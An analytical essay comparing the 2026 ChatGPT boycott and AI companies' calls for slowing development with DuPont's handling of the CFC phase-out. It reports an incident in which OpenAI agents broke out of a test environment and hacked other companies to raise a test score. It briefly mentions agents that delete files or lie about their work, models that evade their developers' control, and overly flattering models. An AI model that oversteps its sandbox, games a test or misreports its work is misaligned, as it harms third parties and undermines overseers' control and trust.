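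The boycott grew quickly at the end of February. Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the chatbot Claude, lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The next day, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) linked Claude's rise to anger over OpenAI's $200 million contract.

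The campaign's numbers are large, but most don't count lost customers. In February its website claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their $20-a-month subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. By early March the claim was 2.5 million, which FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explained included people who had only promised to stop using the app or had shared news of the boycott. A commenter in the online discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* had noticed that the counter seemed to include anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which was for canceling a subscription.

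The organizers later claimed 4.5 million supporters and estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. They also said this had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. That figure can't be a measured loss, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Brockman said in November that the company could be ready to go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026).

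Independent measurements show a sharp but brief reaction. The research firm Sensor Tower found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent after the Pentagon deal and that downloads fell 13 percent in a day (eWeek, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). The organizers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600 percent. We can't tell from either uninstall figure how many users left, because we don't know how many people uninstall the app on a normal day.

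Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* compares the boycott with the size of the business. ChatGPT then had about 900 million weekly users, roughly 50 million of whom paid. If the organizers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is right, about 0.4 percent of paying customers left. At $20 a month each, that would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or 0.16 percent of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. Alberto also calculated that even if 10 million people quit, 5 percent of them paying customers, OpenAI would lose only about $120 million a year.

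ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps had also been falling before anyone organized against it. It fell from 69 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent a year later, while Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok grew. Some of the people who left in March would probably have left anyway.

The boycott may still have influenced OpenAI's policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, which was close to one of QuitGPT's demands. Altman was also facing criticism from elsewhere, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone, but bad publicity can change a company's policy even when the company loses very few sales.

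### What could users switch to?

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted QuitGPT, argues that boycotts work when they are narrow and easy. Leaving ChatGPT is about as easy as giving up aerosols was, because several rivals offer similar products, often for free.

Unlike a pump bottle, which contained no CFCs, Claude is itself a frontier model, so moving to it from ChatGPT is more like buying CFCs from Allied Chemical instead of DuPont. Alberto reports that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in the first months of 2026, so some of the money that left OpenAI went to another company that trains ever stronger models. QuitGPT never set out to limit AI, so this was not a failure by its own standards, but its success in moving customers is only weak evidence that a boycott could restrain the industry.

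Few customers seem willing to give up AI altogether. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor, and 10 would stop using AI tools. The survey was small and the price rise hypothetical, so the exact shares mean little. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a survey firm, says people who call themselves "anti-AI in general" are using it too.

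As with CFCs, whether a substitute is available depends on the use. Someone who wants help with a letter is like a deodorant buyer, because they can use an older model, a small model that runs on a laptop, or no AI. A company that relies on AI agents to write and test software for hours at a time is more like a refrigerator maker, because an older model may not be able to do the work.

Some users prefer an older model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users objected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies the movement to keep it, known as Keep4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release, with around two weeks' notice. The episode shows that a newer model is not always better for the customer, and that customers can keep an old one only as long as the company chooses to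 run it. It does not show that people prefer safer models, since OpenAI had withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

### Consumers and businesses

A consumer boycott can affect only part of the industry's revenue. OpenAI began 2026 with about 60 percent of its revenue from consumers and 40 percent from businesses. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most revenue now came from businesses, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's. OpenAI had not expected business revenue to catch up until the end of the year. Consumer revenue was growing too, by 20 percent in July alone, so the boycott had evidently not done lasting damage.

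In November Brockman still put the business share above half, while Friar said the split was even, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Treating it as even is accurate enough for judging a boycott. Anthropic depends much more on businesses. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that businesses brought in roughly 80 percent of its revenue, and that in April more than 1,000 customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year.

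Large buyers of AI have more power than any individual shopper and could demand better evidence of safety, much as AT&T and other electronics makers refused parts made with CFC-113. But AT&T already had another way to clean circuit boards, and a bank or software company would also need a product to switch to.

### Four possible replacements for the makers

A replacement that users like may be worth little to OpenAI or Anthropic, just as the pump bottle was worth little to DuPont. The table compares four possible replacements.

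| Candidate | Does it exist in 2026? | Would buyers accept it? | Would today's leading companies profit? | Would it remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present models, sold more widely | Yes | Mostly, if nobody offered anything better | At first, if all of them stopped training stronger models | It would limit future dangers but leave present ones |
| Narrow systems for one task | Yes, for some tasks | For those tasks | Some would, but specialists might gain more | Much of the risk of losing control, but not misuse |
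| General systems that answer but do not act | Partly; the more ambitious version is a research program | For questions, but not for work they want done | Probably less than they do now | Only if nobody connects them to tools |
| Equally capable models with demonstrated safety | No | Yes | Yes | It depends on what the company has demonstrated |

### Selling present models more widely

The leading companies could stop training stronger models and concentrate on finding more customers for the ones they have. They could also make these models cheaper and adapt them to more kinds of work.

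If no company offered anything better, most customers would presumably keep paying for the AI models they had. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to go public, reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. But better models now appear every few months, so the figure doesn't show that customers would leave if every company stopped releasing them. It is stronger evidence that a company that stopped alone would soon lose its customers.

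Newer models can also be cheaper to use. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Buyers would find a limit that blocked these savings harder to accept than one that only stopped models from becoming more capable.

Whether the companies would profit depends on competition. Suppose a company earns 100 from its customers, spends 50 on running its models and spends 40 on developing the next ones, leaving a profit of 10. If every company stops developing stronger models, its profit rises to 50. But its rivals then catch up, frontier models become a commodity, as CFCs did, and customers start to choose on price. If prices fall by half, the company earns 50, which only covers the cost of running its models. Selling twice as much at the lower price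 doesn't help if running costs double too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it could survive a pause. But it had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can afford only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Some of that growth could come from selling present models to new customers, and the same computers could run them. Mowshowitz says, however, that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

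This replacement would help most with the dangers of systems that don't exist yet. It would do nothing about people who misuse present models. Companies could also keep making those models more capable by giving them better tools or running many copies together. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly notes that models would still improve under a cap on the computing power used in training, as companies found better data and methods.

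### Narrow systems

The best-known case for "tool AI" comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining three qualities in one system: high intelligence, the ability to work on almost anything, and the freedom to act on its own. He thinks society could keep most of the benefits of AI by building tools that lack at least one of these. Finke cites Aguirre's earlier work as an example of the view that some levels of AI capability should never be developed, so for Aguirre these tools would be a lasting replacement.

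Systems built for one task are the simplest kind of tool AI, and some are excellent. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and has become a standard aid in biology. It can't write an email or plan a cyberattack, but a drug company that wants protein structures doesn't need it to.

Many customers pay for a general model because their work is varied. An office worker may want to summarize a contract, fix a spreadsheet and translate a letter in one morning. A set of narrow tools could do all this, but someone would have to choose among them and connect them. If another AI system did that job, the combination would start to resemble the general system it was meant to replace.

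Software is a harder case. Rijo reports that Anthropic's business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, and Friar named coding first among the sources of OpenAI's growth. A company could keep a valuable market by selling a model that only writes software, but that model could still be dangerous, because writing software is also the skill that matters most for hacking and for building stronger AI.

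Today's leading AI companies would not necessarily win the market for narrow tools. Their advantage is the money and computing power to train one very large model that does many jobs. A small system for reading medical scans depends more on good scans, which hospitals have, than on data centers. Narrow AI might therefore be like the hydrocarbons that replaced CFCs in sprays, which worked well for users but had too many suppliers to make the old producers rich. Google is better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic because it already has AlphaFold and a large business outside AI.

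A protein model will not resist being switched off or pursue goals of its own, so narrow systems would remove much of the risk that people lose control of AI, but they would not prevent misuse. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had taken a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it look for them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, though making such a substance is much harder than designing it.

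### Systems that answer but do not act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes a system that is general but has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI and describe it in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio hopes that the system would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would learn to explain the world rather than to please people or complete tasks.

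In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build Scientist AI, which is still a research program. LawZero started with about $30 million, while Anthropic alone had more than 4,000 times as much on hand in 2026. A simpler version already exists, since anyone can use a chatbot only to ask questions. But the model behind such a chatbot is often the same one that companies use to run agents, so what limits it to answering questions is the software around it, and that limit is easy to remove.

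Buyers would accept such a substitute for some purposes. ChatGPT became popular by answering questions, and a doctor or researcher might pay more for honest probabilities than for fluent prose. But the market is moving toward agents that do the work themselves. Friar credited part of OpenAI's recent growth to business assistants, and the Morningstar analyst explained that agents are so lucrative for Anthropic because they take many steps to complete a task, and each step uses more of the computing that customers pay for. A company that sold only answers would give up its fastest-growing market, unless buyers paid much more for each answer.

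The danger would also return if someone turned the answers into actions. A simple program could send the system the question "What should I do next to reach this goal?", carry out the answer and repeat. The person using it would then have built an agent, even though the system itself would still have no goals. Truthful answers can also be as useful to a terrorist as to a doctor.

Bengio also suggests using Scientist AI as a guard for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm and block it if the chance was too high. Leading companies would find this use much more attractive because they could keep selling agents. But Scientist AI would then be a safety device for frontier AI rather than a substitute for it, and it would work only if it could judge the plans of a system that might be more capable than itself.

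### Equally capable models with demonstrated safety

Models with demonstrated safety would be the closest thing to HFC-134a. Customers could keep using AI as they do now, and only companies with a lot of money and expertise could make the models. If governments allowed only such models, the leading companies might even gain, because smaller rivals would struggle to meet the standard.

They might also find some buyers even if no rule required it. A refrigerator with CFCs worked well for its owner, while everyone shared the damage to the ozone layer. An AI agent that deletes files or lies about its work harms the customer directly, so customers have their own reasons to pay for reliability. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. A cheaper and more dangerous product could win that part of the market unless governments removed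 it, as was true of CFCs competing with HFC-134a.

No such product exists. Companies test their models and publish the results, but a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in a situation the testers didn't think of. Finke describes determining when risks are low enough to continue development as an open problem.

Finke describes an ambitious 2023 plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to replace tests with mathematical proof. Researchers would first work out what procedures a neural network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary computer code. They would then prove that the code meets a set of safety requirements. Each step is hard, and so is writing the requirements. A proof can address a rule like "Never send data outside this network", but it can't address "Never help anyone do serious harm" until someone defines harm precisely enough for a computer to check.

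Even a convincing demonstration would cover only the dangers it was designed for. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide AI risks into misuse by people, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and harm to society as a whole. A model that follows its owner's instructions perfectly could still help the owner attack someone. Mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power could happen without any AI system misbehaving. Similarly, HFCs were safe for the ozone layer but bad for the climate.

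Someone would also have to decide what counts as a demonstration. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition a treaty sets, whether or not they have dealt with the underlying risk. A test that is easy to verify may miss the real danger, while a better test may be easier to dispute. Finke therefore recommends first limiting AI for a fixed period and creating an organization to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. DuPont's 1975 pledge is a warning against leaving this undecided, since the company named no one to judge the evidence.

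### How AI differs from CFCs

The most serious difference from CFCs is that the capability customers pay for may be the hazard. Refrigerator buyers didn't need the chlorine in CFCs, so chemists could remove it and keep a gas that boiled at the right temperature. Grey and Segerie argue that the abilities behind AI progress also create the risks. A system that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands people better might be better at manipulating them.

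Like frontier AI, CFCs were dangerous partly because of a property that made them useful. The stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. Chemists found compounds that were stable enough indoors but less stable in the open air. AI researchers may find a similar compromise, such as a model that is excellent at medicine but contains little knowledge of weapons. Separating the ability to do AI research from the ability to make AI more dangerous looks harder.

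CFCs were also a small and barely profitable part of DuPont's business, so the company could give them up without much financial harm. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI. DuPont would still have had its plastics and fibers if its CFC substitutes had failed, but these companies might not survive if a substitute for frontier AI failed. Google is more like DuPont because it has a huge advertising business, so it might find a limit on frontier AI easier to accept. But it also has good reason to fear losing a market that could affect its other products.

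Governments also want to lead in AI for security reasons, whereas they did not expect a larger supply of CFCs to help them win a war. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead that a long pause could erase if China did not take part. Under the ozone treaty, rich countries could pay poorer ones to switch through the Multilateral Fund, whose payments *Lessons from Ozone* puts at more than $4 billion by 2023. It is hard to imagine any payment persuading a government to give up something it considers vital to its security.

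But governments do sometimes give up powerful technologies. Harrison points out in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) that Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons program in the 1960s and that Kazakhstan gave up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Both had strategic reasons to do so, and both faced public opposition to nuclear weapons at home. Finke notes that countries accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have seen as an intrusion, because they believed the danger was extreme. If governments came to see AI as an extreme danger too, they might regard a limit on it as part of their security.

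CFCs were also easier to measure, since officials could count them in pounds. Dangerous AI has no such unit, so computing power is the usual proxy, but the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year.

### Where the cases are alike

Frontier AI, like CFCs before it, comes from a small number of companies, and Harrison compares its developers with DuPont and the other large chemical firms. AI may be the more concentrated industry, because dozens of companies around the world made CFCs. Regulators could watch a few developers and their data centers. But a model can be copied far more easily than a CFC factory, and if a company releases one for anyone to download, it can spread far beyond the firms that regulators are watching.

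Replacements might also appear only after governments regulate. *Lessons from Ozone* argues that substitutes DuPont had described as impossible became straightforward once regulation stopped companies from selling CFCs. This understates the difficulty, but research on substitutes did grow rapidly after the treaty, an example of induced innovation. Requiring companies to show that a model is safe before selling it might have a similar effect. At present, a company that spends an extra year proving its model safe gives its rivals a year to take its customers, but under such a rule the rivals would have to do the same work before they could sell theirs.

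In 1987 chemists already had a list of promising compounds to work on as substitutes for CFCs. AI researchers have several ideas for substitutes but no comparable list, and they disagree about whether some of the ideas could ever work. A rule can make research more profitable, but it cannot guarantee that a substitute exists. Harrison concluded in 2023 that frontier AI had "no obvious substitutes" and that its makers were therefore much less likely to support phasing it out. That is still a fair description of a full phase-out, but under a limit on stronger models, the companies could still sell the models they already have.

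### Was the ozone problem too easy?

On September 16, 2024, the 37th anniversary of the Montreal Protocol, Dlal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, that the treaty was one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that people often misunderstand it. The commenter argued that the industry was concentrated, with very few factories, and that substitution was very easy, which made this "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a poor guide to harder ones such as climate change and AI.

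One respondent accepted much of this but pointed out that countries still had to agree to act together. The respondent argued that AI was also concentrated in a handful of leading companies, all in one country, and that governments could fairly easily pause most of them for a while if they wanted to. The respondent did not claim that a pause would be a good idea or make AI safe, only that people tend to underestimate how much is possible when the political will exists.

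The objection relies too much on hindsight. CFCs were easy to replace in deodorants, but in 1987 even the industry did not think a full phase-out was feasible. The problem looks simple now partly because companies solved the difficult parts after governments had committed themselves.

The commenter is more convincing about other advantages that the ozone negotiators had. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined. Some people argue that a country would also gain from restraining AI on its own, because it would be among the victims of any system it built and couldn't control. But Harrison observes that governments don't behave as if they believed this, since they are pushing ahead with AI.

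The reply is right that there are few leading companies, but their all being in one country is more of a problem than it suggests. A short pause would be easier to impose because a single government could do it, but that government would have a strong reason not to if it thought developers in China would use the time to catch up. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a pause of a few weeks would reduce the lead much less than a pause of a year.

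Germany's nuclear phase-out is another precedent. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's nuclear power plants, a change expected to earn their owners about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima disaster the next year, it decided to close the plants instead, and the last shut down in 2023. Harrison gives protesters part of the credit. The owners had no replacement of equal value, and several sued for compensation. Germans could still get electricity from other sources, so this case supports the idea that a government can overrule producers when users have alternatives.

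Harrison estimates that protest raised the likelihood of the late-1970s CFC bans by 5 to 25 percentage points, and that of the stricter 1990 treaty limits by 1 to 10 points. These estimates deserve caution, because Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and says that the interpretation might be wrong. *Lessons from Ozone* denies that consumers mattered, although many Americans had stopped buying spray cans before the federal ban. Shoppers helped where they had a substitute, but they could not do the same with refrigerators and cannot yet do so with the AI that businesses use.

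The short pause in the forum reply would require much less of a substitute than the ozone treaty did. DuPont had to give up CFCs permanently. During a pause, AI companies could keep selling the models they had already released, and would need enough revenue from them to cover their costs until the pause ended.

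## Are AI companies' calls for limits in 2026 like DuPont's support for a treaty?

AI companies' calls for limits in 2026 are more like DuPont's 1986 letter than its 1988 promise. In 1986 DuPont asked for an international limit that would let it keep selling CFCs, and in 1988 it agreed to stop making them. The leading AI companies want to improve their models more slowly while they keep selling the ones they have. Anthropic has made some sacrifices before any law requires them, which DuPont had hardly done by 1986, but so far these have slowed AI progress very little.

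### From the July letter to the November essay

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

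A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying it expected that the world might have to slow AI development "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

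Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did ask in September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
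- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators.

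Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let government agencies or licensed organizations test it, and admit evaluators. The government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk, even ones used only inside the company. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

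Two days after the essay appeared, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described pleas for strict limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made on the same day. OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

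| | DuPont | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to stop | If "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs caused harm | Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible |
| One central rule | A treaty, with American rules to match | A federal law; Anthropic's first draft would have overridden some state laws |
| Burden on rivals | The same limits for European producers | The same rules for American rivals, and export controls against Chinese ones |
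| Given up before any rule | Very little by 1986 | Some delays, and access for outside evaluators |
| What it would sell afterwards | CFCs under a limit, then more expensive replacements | Present models, and stronger ones somewhat later |

### A promise to stop, with conditions

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". But he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Like DuPont in 1975, he does not say what evidence would lead the company to stop, and the company would judge that evidence itself.

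AI companies have made more detailed promises in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model must have before the company continues training it or releases it. In its September 2023 framework, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. That December, OpenAI said it would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" even with safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a danger threshold too early, it would pause development or release, or add other protections.

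All three companies later made their promises depend more on what their rivals did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It still committed to halting development at the "critical" level until it had adequate protections.

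Anthropic made the biggest change. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. It would now delay development only if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

The frameworks still contain specific thresholds. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, according to the AI education company SmarterX. Companies also delayed some work in 2026. OpenAI held back its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. In November, Anthropic decided it needed better security and alignment (making models reliably do what their developers intend) before training its next generation of models.

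DuPont never had to revise its 1975 pledge, because "reputable evidence" could mean almost anything. The AI companies made promises specific enough to become inconvenient, and then rewrote them. Outsiders can compare the versions, but they can't rely on a promise to pause if the company can withdraw it shortly before it would apply. Embedded evaluators would make it harder to break a promise quietly, but under Amodei's September plan they would check and report, and the company would still decide whether to stop.

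### A federal rule and the leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

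A company that sells the same product everywhere has a practical reason to want one rule. Industry opposed state bans on CFC sprays in the 1970s, and DuPont later wanted American rules to match the treaty. But a company can also use a single rule to escape stricter ones.

Safety advocates thought the bill did this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's bill might even make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. For example, if evaluators found that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus but knew of no one planning to try, the word "imminent" might leave the government with no power to act until an attack was close.

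Anthropic first defended the bill as "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company then promised to rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so offering such a weak one was a bad sign.

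Amodei's November proposals are stronger. Evaluators would need a license, and the government could block training as well as release. He also wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, with states free to go further. This fits his position in 2025, when he publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. But he wrote this after the leak, so it may partly be a response to the criticism.

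With the draft bill, Anthropic seems to have faced a choice like DuPont's in 1986, when a mild rule was attractive because a harsh one seemed likely. In the earlier invented example, a producer backed a treaty once it thought a harsh law was more than 50 percent likely. By October, Anthropic had a similar reason to offer Congress something milder than the FRONTIER Act. But that threat is probably not the whole explanation, because Anthropic had promoted the ideas behind the draft bill since June, when Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That was before the Hugging Face breach became public and before anger surged in Congress in September.

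### The burden on rivals

DuPont wanted its European competitors to face the same limits it did. Anthropic wants American companies to follow common rules, but it also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. It argues that Chinese AI developers have excellent researchers and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. The chip controls make Anthropic's proposals less even-handed than DuPont's, because a Chinese company can't escape them by making its models safer, whereas a country could avoid the ozone treaty's trade limits by joining. The American government has its own security reasons for the controls, apart from any benefit to Anthropic.

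Critics also suspect the company of wanting to suppress open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making "the case to stop open source" and to concentrate power in Anthropic. The company says it has never advocated a ban on such models, but it does want a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model.

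Testing rules can burden small companies more than large ones even when the rules are the same for everyone. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but 20 percent from one with $100 million. A law can avoid most of this harm by covering only the most capable models or the largest developers.

But a rule that covers only the strongest models also slows the leaders and lets others catch up. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of that lead. A company that cared only about its market position would have little reason to ask for such a rule, unless it expected export controls to slow its Chinese rivals even more.

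### What Anthropic has given up so far

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model from theft.

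Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Both can be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic may lose sales if its next model comes out six weeks late, because most of its revenue comes from models released in the past six months, and six weeks is almost a quarter of that time. But its researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay, with help from its present models. Progress toward dangerous capabilities therefore slows much less than the training schedule does.

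Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the last two are based on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

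Anthropic has also let in outside evaluators and moved a significant number of researchers from making its models more capable to making them safer. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

When DuPont asked for a limit in 1986, it was still making as many CFCs as customers would buy. Anthropic has done more than ask for limits, before any law required it to. But in 1988 DuPont promised to close its whole CFC business, which is much more than any AI company has offered. That promise was easier to make because CFCs were such a small part of DuPont's business.

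### What would the companies sell afterwards?

Under Amodei's plan, AI companies would sell much the same products as now, so none of them would need a substitute for frontier AI. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The main reason to compare the calls of 2026 with DuPont's 1986 letter is that companies find it fairly easy to support a limit that leaves their product on the market. DuPont's managers apparently understood that a limit on CFCs would eventually lead to a phase-out. Amodei, by contrast, expects AI to keep improving and the slower pace to make this safe.

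Lifland doubts that a modest slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. A long pause would test the companies' willingness to accept restraint much more than anything they have proposed.

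### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. He responded to Amodei's September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that insisting on their own rules would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, The Patriot Post, 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Sacks made the same charge against the November plan.

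People who want regulation have a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the companies may just want to block new competitors.

Each company could slow down without asking permission, as Sacks rightly says, but one that does so alone may just lose customers to its rivals, as a CFC producer would have. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which bars competitors from jointly holding back supply to raise prices. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The CFC producers did not need a private agreement, because governments set the limits. A public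 rule would also solve much of the antitrust problem for AI companies, though officials would still have to watch for higher prices.

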